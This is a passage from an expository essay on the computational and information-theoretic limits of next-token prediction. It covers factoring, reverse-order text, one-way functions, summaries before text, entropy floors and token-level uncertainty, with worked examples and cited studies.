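Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that networks of reasonable size probably cannot represent a solution, because such a network would be an efficient factoring algorithm. This argument works only when the numbers are large. An efficient algorithm exists for products of five-digit primes, and a wide enough network could do thousands of trial divisions in parallel. Perhaps GPT-2 Medium had too little computation in each pass, or perhaps training could not find the method because a partial factoring procedure doesn't improve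 the predictions. The losses fit both explanations. Training a network to write out the trial divisions before its answer would help decide between them.

The numbers that protect websites are far larger. A common key for RSA encryption is the product of two primes of about 1,024 bits each and has 617 decimal digits. Trial division would have to try some 10³⁰⁵ primes. Much faster methods exist, but in 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues still needed about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over many machines, to factor RSA-250, a 250-digit challenge number, which set a record. On ordinary computers, the running time of the best published method grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits.

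As with SHA-256, no one has proved that factoring is hard, and there are more reasons to doubt it. A sufficiently large quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI also did not say whether the weaknesses they disclosed on 5 December 2026 affect factoring. For now, a predictor given a new 617-digit product has no known way to work out the factors.

Even then, most of the difficulty lies in the first half of the first factor. In 1996 Don Coppersmith found an efficient way to factor a product given the leading half of the bits of one prime. A token-by-token predictor would lose roughly 500 bits on the first half of the factor, but it would then have those bits and could feasibly compute the rest of the line. A model can instead memorise the factors of famous challenge numbers such as RSA-250, since they appear on many web pages.

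### English and French in reverse

Ordinary text is also slightly harder to predict backwards. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on filtered web pages, with about 27 billion tokens in each language and a context of 256 tokens. In English the loss was 2.880 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards, a difference of 0.76 per cent. In French it was 2.788 and 2.862, a difference of 2.65 per cent. The loss was higher backwards in all the other languages they tried, including Finnish, Vietnamese, Arabic and Tagalog.

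Larger networks showed a larger difference:

| Parameters | Extra loss backwards, English | Extra loss backwards, French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | 0.15% |
| 55.6 million | 0.26% | 1.64% |
| 162 million | 0.49% | 2.07% |
| 405 million | 0.76% | 2.65% |

The difference also grew as they lengthened the context from 16 to 512 tokens, so it seems to depend on connections between distant parts of a text. It stayed the same when they rebuilt the token vocabulary from reversed text, so it isn't caused by how the software cuts words into tokens. It is also too large to be chance variation between training runs, since four runs in Greek gave a difference of 2.46 per cent, give or take 0.18.

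The two directions share one floor. The floor for French is unknown, but the backward network's loss must be at least 0.074 nats per token above it, or the forward network's loss would be below it. Over a passage of 256 tokens, the difference between the two losses adds up to about 27 bits in French and 8 bits in English. At least that much of the backward loss is therefore not due to missing information. The comparison gives no such minimum for the forward network, whose loss could be close to the floor or far above it.

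In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, compared how well people could guess the next letter of a text with how well they could guess the previous one. They found guessing the previous letter much harder, but their scores were only slightly worse.

Papadopoulos and colleagues propose a milder mechanism to explain why language is easier to predict forwards than backwards, since nothing in an ordinary web page resembles the factoring of large numbers. For example, 20 random bits x₁ to x₂₀ can be turned into 20 new bits y₁ to y₂₀ by setting y₁ = x₁ and each later y to 1 if the corresponding x differs from the one before it, and to 0 otherwise. Each y depends on at most two of the x's, but x₂₀ depends on all 20 y's, because it is 1 only when an odd number of them are 1. A rule with few dependencies often has an inverse with many, and networks learn rules with few dependencies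 more easily.

They tested this by teaching networks a similar rule in both directions, then changing a few of its dependencies and training for another 400 steps. With six changes, the forward network reached a loss of 0.367 and the backward one 0.387. With two changes, the losses were 0.347 and 0.353, a difference within the margin of error. They suggest that languages evolved to suit forward learners, since people can teach each other a new usage only if it is a simple change in the forward direction. That is plausible, but the experiment used strings of bits and cannot confirm it for French. If the explanation is right, reading backwards is only a computational barrier, since a computer can invert rules like these quickly.

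### Why predicting the factors means finding them

For large primes, the difference between the two orders follows mathematically from the assumption that factoring is hard. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider documents of the form "The prime factors of m are p × q", with p and q chosen at random. A program can easily produce whole documents of this form by picking two primes, multiplying them and writing the sentence with the product in its place.

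Suppose an efficient program could produce the same documents one token at a time, using only the text so far. Anyone who wanted to factor a number could write the beginning of the sentence with that number as m and let the program continue. If the program's distribution were close to the true one, it would usually write the factors, and the person could check them with a single multiplication. Cao and Vempala assume that for large enough numbers no efficient algorithm finds the factors more than 1 per cent of the time. Under this assumption, the statistical distance between the program's documents and the real ones is at least 0.99, where 1 means the two never produce the same text.

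Gabriel Wu had made this argument two years earlier, in *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* (2023), along with an example that isolates the role of order. A program can write a random prime one digit at a time. At each step it tries random endings for the digits so far until it finds one that gives a prime, writes the next digit of that prime and discards the rest. This works because primes are common and easy to recognise. So the factoring document is hard to write because the product commits the program to two particular primes before it has written either, not simply because the document contains primes.

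More training cannot remove this limit. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that next-token models that run in polynomial time cannot match distributions whose next-token probabilities are hard to compute, however much data and computation go into training them. The only exception they found is a model whose number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, because such a model would have room to store the answers.

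### How much the order can add to the loss

Finzi and colleagues turned the argument into a statement about time-bounded entropy. They take a one-way permutation, which is a one-way function f that pairs every n-bit input with its own n-bit output. Let X be a random input and Y = f(X). Then for every constant c, once n is large enough,

$$H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(Y)+H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(X\mid Y)\;>\;H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(X)+H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(Y\mid X)+c\log n.$$

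The proof compares the terms one by one. Because f only rearranges the n-bit strings, X and Y are both uniformly random, and predicting each on its own takes n bits, up to a constant. Predicting Y from X takes almost no bits, since a program can compute f. The remaining term is the number of bits needed to predict X from Y.

Let φ(Y) be the probability that the best efficient model gives to the correct X. The definition of time-bounded entropy requires that the model can produce samples, so running it once finds the correct X with an average probability of E[φ(Y)]. Since f is one-way, this average must fall below 1/nᶜ for every c. By Jensen's inequality, the expected loss E[log 1/φ(Y)] is at least log 1/E[φ(Y)], and therefore at least c log n.

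The guaranteed difference is only 10 bits when n = 1,000 and c = 1, although X contains 1,000 bits. The guarantee is weak because the definition of a one-way function rules out only inverters whose success rate falls no faster than some power of n. The proof converts any bound on the success rate into a bound on loss, so if no efficient program could invert f with probability above 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the expected loss on X would be at least 500 bits. The theorem doesn't directly cover products of primes, because they aren't uniformly random strings, but the same conversion applies to them.

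An efficient model that predicts the easy direction well must therefore assign inconsistent probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, it should give a pair X and Y the same joint probability whether it predicts X first or Y first. Finzi and colleagues proved that for some pairs the two probabilities must differ by a factor that grows faster than any power of n.

They also ran an experiment whose easy direction was easier to learn than multiplication. It again used the chaotic cellular automaton rule 30, but with 8 steps instead of the 48 that their networks could not learn. The networks now reached the floor when predicting the final row from the first, but in the reverse direction a gap remained as the rows got longer. Here too the numbers were small enough for a computer to search, so the result is evidence about what networks learn, not about what is infeasible.

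### Compression and the freedom to choose an order

Good predictors make good compressors, but two results from October 2026 show why the reverse can fail. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, consider a text that consists of the 2n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator followed by the n-bit seed that produced it. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the receiver can recover the output by rerunning the generator. The compressed text is then n bits long, which is exactly the entropy of the original.

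An efficient next-token predictor reaches the generator's output before the seed, and at that point the output looks like 2n coin flips. Mazor and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, the predictor's total loss must exceed the floor by almost n bits once n is large. For a 1,000-bit seed, the floor is 1,000 bits, and the predictor's loss is close to 2,000 bits on the output alone. Any loss on the seed is additional.

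The compressor has the advantage because it can read to the end before it writes anything. Mazor and colleagues found that this advantage disappears if the code must be monotone, meaning that it keeps texts in alphabetical order. Texts with the same beginning are neighbours in that order, so a monotone code gives them neighbouring codewords. The share of all codewords in that stretch can serve as the probability of the beginning, and comparing the shares for a beginning and for the same beginning plus one more token gives the probability of that token. A good monotone compressor therefore yields an equally good next-token predictor. Conversely, a standard method turns a predictor into a monotone compressor that uses at most 2 extra bits for the whole text. If one-way functions did not exist, any efficient compressor close to the entropy, monotone or not, would yield a nearly optimal predictor.

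Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* that, for any one-way function f, an efficient left-to-right program that relies only on the text so far cannot come close to producing f(X) followed by X. Its output diverges from the true distribution by more than log n bits. The paper also considers programs that may insert each new token anywhere in the text. For them the task is trivial, because they can write X first and then put f(X) in front of it.

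Writing from right to left would solve that case as well, but no fixed order works for some texts. One example is the output of a pseudorandom generator without its seed, because the bits look random in whatever order a program writes them. Arnon and colleagues nevertheless constructed a generator whose output an inserting program can produce exactly. The program writes groups of random bits, uses each group to determine one bit of a seed, and appends the generator's output for that seed. It then hides the seed by inserting another random bit before or after each of the original ones. However, under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, an ordinary program can easily produce some texts that an inserting program cannot.

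These results concern programs that generate their own text. A model that predicts a web page from left to right has to take the tokens in the order they appear, and being able to insert tokens would not help it factor a number already on the page. If developers trained a model to fill in pages in any order it selected, it could reach a low loss on Yudkowsky's list by filling in the primes before their product. That training would encourage factoring less than left-to-right training, where failing to factor the product increases the loss.

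### Text that gives the outcome first

A participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's argument generalized from examples like these. If a text reports the steps of a process in the order they happened, a predictor does best by imitating the process. But writers often state an outcome before the events that led to it. A predictor then has to reason from effects to causes, a task that wasn't part of the process, so training on such text can produce something more powerful than an imitator. This contrast is slightly overstated, because even a text in causal order omits many of the causes behind it, including most of the writer's thoughts.

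The participant's example was a model trained on records of chess games that give the winner before the moves. The participant thought that starting a game with the announcement that White wins would produce superhuman play, but that announcement carries very little information. If White wins 40 per cent of the games in the training data, it carries log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 1.3 bits, spread over perhaps eighty moves. This is exactly the divergence between the games that White won and all the games. A perfect predictor would continue with the moves of people who happened to win, which differ only slightly from ordinary human moves. Announcing a rarer outcome, such as a win against the strongest chess program, would change the play more, but there are almost no human games from which the model could learn it.

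As an extreme case, the participant imagined texts that list the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs. Given a circuit and the output 1, a perfect predictor would give inputs that make the circuit produce 1. Finding such inputs is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so this predictor could solve all of those problems. The participant did not expect any real model to do this, but attributed that to the limits of architectures and training rather than to the loss.

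The loss is part of the reason, however, because it is an average over the lines that occur. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs, only one combination of them produces a 1, and the writer chose the inputs at random. The hard line, where the output is 1, would come up about once in 10³⁰ lines, so a predictor that could not solve it would lose practically nothing on average. On the other lines the output is 0, which nearly every combination produces, so the predictor lacks the information to determine the inputs, and no calculation can supply it. Difficulty that arises only in rare cases therefore barely affects the loss. Computational difficulty keeps the loss high only when a circuit is hard to invert on typical inputs, as a one-way function is.

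Another participant questioned what the difficulty of a task reveals about a model that does badly at it. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, perfect play would require breaking RSA. A player who chooses at random still wins a third of the time, which is not evidence of skill at cryptography. Similarly, the backward network's objective in the prime experiment rewarded factoring without limit, but the network learned how large the factors tend to be.

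The argument from outcomes to causes is more convincing when the inverse takes work but is feasible. Someone can make a Sudoku by removing digits from a completed grid, without solving the puzzle. The magazine prints the puzzle before the solution, so a predictor has to solve it. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, and a model that deduces only some of the digits has a lower loss than one that deduces none, so training can improve the model gradually. In the prime experiment, the feasible inverse was division, which the backward network learned to within 0.02 nats.

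## A summary placed before the text it summarises

A product of two primes determines its factors, so the difficulty of predicting them is purely computational. Many ordinary pages, by contrast, are hard to predict because they put a summary before the text it summarises. A newspaper prints the headline above the story, and a business report opens with its main points. Whoever wrote the summary had usually read the whole text, but a model that predicts the page from top to bottom reaches the summary first. The information that would determine the summary comes later on the page, and no amount of computation can recover it.

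### A hundred coin flips

Suppose someone flips a fair coin 100 times and publishes the results as a string of H's and T's, with the number of heads in a line above it. The count K equals k with probability C(100, k)/2¹⁰⁰ and has a variance of 25, so its entropy is

$$H(K)=-\sum_{k=0}^{100}P(k)\log_2 P(k)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\cdot 25)\;\approx\;4.37\ \text{bits}.$$

All 2¹⁰⁰ strings are equally likely, so a predictor loses 100 bits on the flips when they come first. It then loses nothing on the count, provided it can add. If the predictor reads the count first, its loss on the flips falls to 100 − 4.37 = 95.63 bits by the chain rule, because the string determines the count.

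The total is 100 bits for each individual string as well as on average, but the split depends on how unusual the count is:

| Heads | Probability of this count | Loss on the count (bits) | Loss on the flips after it (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.0% | 3.65 | 96.35 |
| 60 | 1.1% | 6.5 | 93.5 |
| 70 | 0.002% | 15.4 | 84.6 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ % | 100 | 0 |

To use the count, a predictor tracks how many heads are still to come. If h of the remaining m flips are heads, the probability that the next flip is heads is h/m. This stays close to one half for most of the string, and the last flip is certain. On average, the last three flips account for 1.8 of the 4.37 bits saved.

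These calculations are easy, so a short program reaches the information floor in both orders. Putting the summary first moves some of the loss to the top of the page but does not add to the total, whereas putting a product before its primes does. The 4.37 bits on the count remain for any predictor, however powerful, because nothing earlier on the page depends on how the coin fell.

### A hash as an extreme summary

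A hash is also a short string that the text determines, so a page that prints a text's SHA-256 hash above the text has the same form as the page of coin flips. For 1,000 flips, the count of heads has an entropy of about 6 bits, and reading it first reduces a predictor's loss on the flips by the same amount. The hash of the flips has an entropy of practically 256 bits, and a predictor with unlimited computation would reduce its loss on the flips by all 256. It could list the roughly 2⁷⁴⁴ strings with that hash and spread its probability over them. Its loss would then be 744 bits on the flips, or 1,000 bits including the hash.

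A realistic predictor needs 256 bits for the hash and still needs 1,000 for the flips, for a total of 1,256. The barrier to predicting the hash is missing information, since even an unlimited computer cannot hash flips it has not seen. The barrier to predicting the flips is computational. The hash partly determines them, but SHA-256 is infeasible to invert, so no realistic predictor can use what the hash reveals. If the hash came last, a program that computes SHA-256 would need only 1,000 bits in total.

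The hash is this unpredictable only if the text has enough entropy. If the text is one of 10,000 equally likely passwords, the minimum average loss on the hash is only 13.3 bits. A program that has hashed all the candidates would incur nearly all of that loss on the first four characters, which usually leave a single candidate. It could then predict the other 60 characters and the password without further loss.

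### What a good predictor can still do

A predictor limited by missing information can still improve. A model that assigned equal probability to all 101 possible counts would lose 6.66 bits on the number of heads, and learning the true distribution would reduce that loss by 2.29 bits. An overconfident model that put 99 per cent of its probability on 50, the most likely count, and spread the rest evenly would lose far more, 12.2 bits on average.

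Training therefore favours calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent are right 70 per cent of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make predictions good. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that a model which ignored the context and always predicted the overall frequencies of words would be perfectly calibrated. They also fitted a simple correction to the probabilities of 45 open models, which always reduced the loss by less than a tenth of a per cent. More flexible corrections reduced it by up to about a third of a per cent. Calibration errors that such corrections cannot detect may remain, but poor calibration doesn't seem to be what keeps the loss of these models high.

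A good predictor also uses whatever comes before the summary. If half of all ratings on a restaurant review site are five stars, a quarter are four, an eighth are three, and a sixteenth each are two and one, a rating placed above the review's text has an entropy of 1.875 bits. If the rating follows the title "Never again", one star might have a probability of 90 per cent and two stars 10 per cent, which leaves 0.47 bits. The reviewer's name may also help if the model has learned from earlier reviews that this person is hard to please, but the model cannot work out how the meal went that evening. Similarly, a novel's title, author and genre may make a murder in the blurb likely without identifying the victim.

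*Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a network to predict a summary of the text to come, because models that learn only from the next token struggle with planning and long pieces of writing. Predicting the summary has an information floor, as predicting the count of heads does. The network can learn only the part of the summary that the text so far makes likely.

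### Facts missing from the page and facts missing from all text

A fact can be absent from the context and still be easy to predict. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, give the example "Vänern is the largest lake in". Those words do not reveal the country, but many pages name it, and a model that has learned from them will predict "Sweden". A model that gives "Sweden" a low probability has not learned the fact well enough, which more training or a larger network could fix. The shorter beginning "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, and even a model that knew all of geography could not be sure which one a writer would use.

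Other facts appear in no training text. Suppose a new personal website contains the sentence "My first cat was called Biscuit", and the owner has never mentioned the cat in writing before. A model can learn which cat names are popular, but not that this cat was called Biscuit. The information floor is ambiguous here. It is zero if we count every text in the world, including this website, because this page always continues with "Biscuit". For a predictor that has not seen the page, the relevant floor is H(Y | X, D), the entropy of the next token Y given the context X and the training text D. Training on another page about the cat would lower this floor, but using a larger network would not.

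Researchers often call uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from randomness in the data aleatoric. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin to define aleatoric uncertainty, since no context or training data would allow a better forecast than 50 per cent. That limit applies before the coin lands. Once the results are on a page, a reader who sees the flips before the count can work out the count exactly. The same fact can therefore be random to one reader and certain to another, depending on what each has read.

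*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the floor itself into two parts, a division that fits summaries better. A richer context would remove the resolvable part but not the subjective part. Enlarging the model or its training set changes neither. The 4.37 bits on the number of heads are entirely resolvable. A headline is partly subjective, because ten editors given the same story would write ten different headlines. A predictor would still lose some bits on the headline even if the newspaper printed it below the story.

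### Invented words and lottery numbers

Yudkowsky's most extreme example of prediction concerns a fact that exists only in someone's head. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the essay that introduced the hashes and primes, Yudkowsky (2023) imagines a person making up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that hears the first three, perhaps after reading everything the person has posted on social media, gives "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent.

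For a rough estimate, suppose an ordinary predictor has learned that people make up pronounceable words and considers 200,000 candidates equally likely for the fourth word. Its loss on that word is 17.6 bits. If the mind gave the correct word a probability of 20 per cent, its loss would be only 2.3 bits. To do that well regularly, the mind would need to get about 15 bits of information about the next word from the earlier words and the posts. If they contain less than that, greater intelligence cannot make up the difference.

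Blake, a commenter on the essay, doubts that the text contains enough information. A CT scan can reveal a tumour but not which gene mutated, because its resolution is too low, and text may similarly leave out too much detail about the thoughts behind it. Yudkowsky treats the task as a hard problem of inference, which assumes that the information is there, but nobody has measured whether it is. This example is therefore weaker than the one about primes, where the context certainly determines the answer.

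In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit agreed with Yudkowsky that predicting text does not cap a model at human intelligence. He objected that a task's demands do not show what a system trained on it will learn, as encrypted rock-paper-scissors illustrates. He compared predicting text with guessing lottery numbers, which some people try to do because they would love to win, though the difficulty of the task reveals little about them or their abilities. A predictor with limited resources would sensibly spend little effort on a string that follows the words "this is a list of random numbers".

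The comparison is exact for a fair lottery. Drawing six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, and every predictor loses 23.7 bits on a result it has not seen. Numbers that people make up are slightly easier to predict. If a third of people asked for a number from one to ten say seven and the rest choose evenly among the other nine, a model that has learned this habit loses 3.03 bits on average instead of 3.32. It can't reduce the loss further without information about the particular person.

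Kulveit divided human errors in the same way. A writer who always spells "definitely" as "definately" is making a systematic error. A predictor can foresee it after one or two examples, often by imitating the process that causes it. A random slip of the finger is harder to foresee, like the result of a lottery draw.

### Estimates of the floor for real text

Nobody can calculate the entropy of ordinary writing directly, because nobody knows its true probabilities. The usual substitute comes from scaling laws, which are formulas for how the loss falls as developers enlarge a model and its training set. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one to the results of more than 400 training runs:

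$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) explains that Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of natural text. Their value was 1.69 nats per token. Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the data from the published charts, refitted the formula and got about 1.82.

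Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made a newer estimate in November 2026, using web pages collected that August, which most of the models could not have seen in training. They fitted a single floor to 28 groups of models from five families, and the best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits, where a byte is roughly one character of English. The lowest loss they measured was 0.334 nats per byte, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a Chinese model with open weights. If the fitted floor is right, only about 5 per cent of that model's loss is avoidable.

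This estimate is very uncertain, however, because floors from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted the data almost as well. The floor cannot be at the upper end of that range, because the DeepSeek model already has a lower loss, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cut the range off at 0.334. If the floor were 0.260, 22 per cent of the model's loss would be avoidable. A measured loss gives an upper bound on the floor, apart from sampling error, but no measurement shows how low the floor might be.

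The estimated floor also depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to results from models trained on computer programs. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave a substantial floor, while the Farseer formula gave one close to zero. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that process both text and images, warns that finite experiments do not identify the limit, and that fitted limits are sensitive to the choice of data and formula.

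Even a perfectly fitted scaling law cannot separate missing information from a calculation that none of the models can do, because its constant E contains whatever loss remains as models grow. A random plaintext that follows its hash adds the same number of bits to the loss at every realistic model size, so an extrapolation would count those bits as part of the floor, although the true floor for the plaintext is almost zero. Hashes are rare in ordinary writing, so they probably add little to E.

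The length of the context also matters, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave the models at most 1,024 tokens. Claude Shannon thought his 1951 guessing experiments suggested that predictability levels off after about 100 letters of context. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fit a steady decline in the entropy per letter, in proportion to 1/√n for n letters of context, which would eventually bring it to zero.

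*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) extended the test to about 10,000 characters with four language models. On web pages and Wikipedia articles, the loss per character was still falling at that length, though much more slowly than Hilberg's formula implies. On poems, it seemed to level off. Results from three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that the decline is a property of the texts. Cagnetta and colleagues reached the same conclusion at shorter lengths by comparing different kinds of network.

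About half of the decline in the models' average uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens that they could predict almost with certainty, and the rest came from slightly lower uncertainty about the other tokens. One explanation that Scheibner and colleagues consider is that a long text gradually reveals a hidden property it has throughout, such as its subject. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its mathematical model, where a predictor keeps learning the particular grammar that produced the text. A summary at the top of the page comes before the text has provided any of this evidence.

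### Sorting tokens into knowable and unknowable

Neither an average floor nor a model's own uncertainty shows which tokens are unpredictable. When a model splits its probability among four names, it may have failed to retain a fact, or the name may be a free choice. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes the general point that token probabilities alone cannot separate the two cases.

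Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate knowable from unknowable tokens by comparing a small model's predictions with a larger model's. They ran the 7-, 30- and 65-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, and selected tokens where the small model's predictions had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. They labelled a token knowable if the large model's entropy there was below 0.2 bits, and unknowable if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They left out all other tokens.

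They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the label from the small model's internal activity, without access to the large model. To prevent shortcuts, they balanced the two labels overall and after each preceding token. The table gives the probability that the probe ranks a random knowable token above a random unknowable one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Test text | 7B against 30B | 7B against 65B |
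|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, using only the small model's entropy | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia, probe | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Computer code, probe | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| European Parliament proceedings, probe | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers, probe | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The probes were trained only on Wikipedia, so their success on the other texts suggests that they picked up something more general than the style of Wikipedia. But the task was easier than real use would be, because it left out the tokens in between. When Ahdritz and colleagues included those tokens and divided the labels at 1 bit, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from 85 per cent to about 75 per cent.

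They also devised a test that needs no training. They give the small model a passage with one of its own guesses filled in, then a marker for the start of a new document, then the passage again without the guess. The model should repeat the guess if it was uncertain because it lacked a fact, but should still spread its probability over several continuations if it had learned that several are possible. A small network trained on artificial questions behaved this way, copying the suggested answer if the question had one fixed answer and ignoring it if the answer was random each time. With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the test scored 0.71 against the 30B model and 0.68 against the 65B model. It failed on another family of models, Pythia, where it scored about 0.54, no better than the small model's entropy.

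The labels only roughly match their names. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the unknowable group includes facts that the large model also does not know, and that a random passage the large model has memorised would be labelled knowable. The unknowable group would also include the prime factors of a large product, even though the context fully determines them. Because the test sets were built to contain equal numbers of both labels, the results do not show what share of ordinary text is unpredictable.

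Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, estimated the two kinds of uncertainty from a single model. They ran it many times while randomly switching off parts of the network. Their measure of randomness in the data was the average entropy of the runs, and their measure of missing knowledge was the extra entropy of the averaged prediction:

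$$U_{\text{aleatoric}}=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad U_{\text{epistemic}}=H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[\pi_\theta]\big)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(\pi_\theta)\big].$$

Here π_θ is the next-token prediction of one run. If every run gives heads and tails 50 per cent each, the first quantity is 1 bit and the second is zero. If half of the runs give heads 100 per cent and the other half give tails 100 per cent, the first is zero and the second is 1 bit.

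Hundreds of runs per token are too slow for training, so Liu and colleagues used the ordinary loss, which was correlated with missing knowledge, as a stand-in for it. Fine-tuning only on the quarter of tokens with the highest loss improved results on the kind of task used in training but worsened them on others, until the researchers added a second objective that kept the remaining predictions close to those of an ordinarily trained model. The weakness of this stand-in is that unpredictable tokens, such as lottery numbers, have a high loss regardless of the model's knowledge.

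Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead compared separately trained copies of a model. Where the copies disagree, at least one has failed to learn something, but the comparison cannot detect gaps that all the copies share. Most gaps were shared in Delphi, a family of open models, where disagreement accounted for about 9 per cent of the avoidable loss at 447 million parameters and 14 per cent at 9.7 billion, assuming an unavoidable loss of 0.334 nats per byte.

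They also tested a probe, modelled on the one by Ahdritz and colleagues, that estimated how far a model's prediction was from that of a much stronger model. For the largest models in four families, disagreement between copies explained 27 to 54 per cent of the variation in this distance. The probe explained 10 per cent in one family and did worse than a constant guess in the other three. This does not refute the earlier result, because estimating a distance is harder than choosing between two well-separated labels, and the probe had only 1,152 training examples.

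Comparing copies also fails to reveal an infeasible barrier. If a random plaintext followed its hash, well-trained copies would all spread their probability evenly over the possible characters, as they would for a list of fair lottery draws. They would agree in both cases, although the preceding text determines only the plaintext, through its hash.

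## The results of an experiment or the outcome of a news story

A scientific paper describes its methods before its results, so a predictor reaches the results knowing what the researchers did but not what they observed. Suppose a paper reports a trial of a new blood-pressure drug that works the same way as five existing ones. All five lower blood pressure, so the new one probably does too, and a reader who knows the earlier trials well can estimate by how much. But the result also depends on which patients happened to join the trial and which of them happened to get the drug, and the earlier sections of the paper don't include that information. News stories are also partly predictable. Someone who follows a country's politics can often foresee who will win an election, but not an accident such as the winner breaking a leg on the way to the ceremony.

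### A significant result at even odds

Researchers often measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals differ from one another. Suppose a tutoring scheme raises test scores by exactly 0.4 standard deviations on average, and a team compares 50 pupils who get it with 50 who don't. The measured difference between the groups varies by chance from one such experiment to another, with a standard error of

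$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}}=0.2.$$

By convention, the team calls the result statistically significant if a useless scheme would produce a difference this large, in either direction, less than 5 per cent of the time. With groups of this size, the measured difference must be at least about 0.4, which happens to be the true effect. The measured difference is about as likely to fall above the true effect as below it, so the chance of a significant result is 51 per cent. Even someone who knows the true effect therefore loses almost exactly 1 bit when predicting whether the paper reports a significant result.

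Knowing the true effect is more useful in other cases. Suppose earlier research leaves three equally likely possibilities:

| True effect | Chance of a significant result | Expected loss if the predictor knows the effect (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 51% | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 0.16 |

A predictor that can't tell these cases apart gives a significant result a probability of 51 per cent and loses 1 bit on average. A predictor that could infer the true effect from earlier research would lose 0.48 bits, so inference could remove about half of the loss and the rest is due to chance. Chance matters less in larger experiments. With 200 pupils in each group, an effect of 0.4 is significant 98 per cent of the time, and a predictor that knows the effect loses 0.15 bits.

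The measured effect is harder to predict than whether it is statistically significant. In the experiment with 50 pupils per group, the measured effect, printed to two decimal places, has an entropy of about 6.4 bits for someone who knows the true effect. Once the text has given the measured effect and its standard error, a short calculation shows whether the result is significant. A predictor can also lower its loss, without learning anything about tutoring, by learning that journals prefer to publish significant results.

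### Neuroscience abstracts with altered results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 language models with 171 neuroscience experts on a test called BrainBench. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. They changed the result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases", but kept the background and methods the same. The experts picked the version they thought was real. The researchers counted the version with the lower loss per token as each model's choice.

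On average, the models were right 81.4 per cent of the time and the experts 63.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Experts in the top fifth for self-reported knowledge of the topic reached 66.2 per cent. A well-calibrated predictor would have an average log loss of at most 0.69 bits per choice with the models' accuracy and up to 0.95 bits with the experts', compared with 1 bit for guessing.

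Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts by looking for passages that were hard to compress by ordinary means but easy for the models to predict. They found this sign of memorisation in the Gettysburg Address but not in the abstracts. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated before the training data ended. The models did much worse when they were given only the edited sentences, so they must have been using the background and methods too, not just relying on whether the edited sentences sounded odd.

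### Effect sizes in social science and economics

BrainBench is easier than predicting a results section, because it supplies two finished versions, one of which is right. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model could predict the size of effects, in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulate how such people would respond to each version of a survey, and compared the simulated differences between versions with the real ones.

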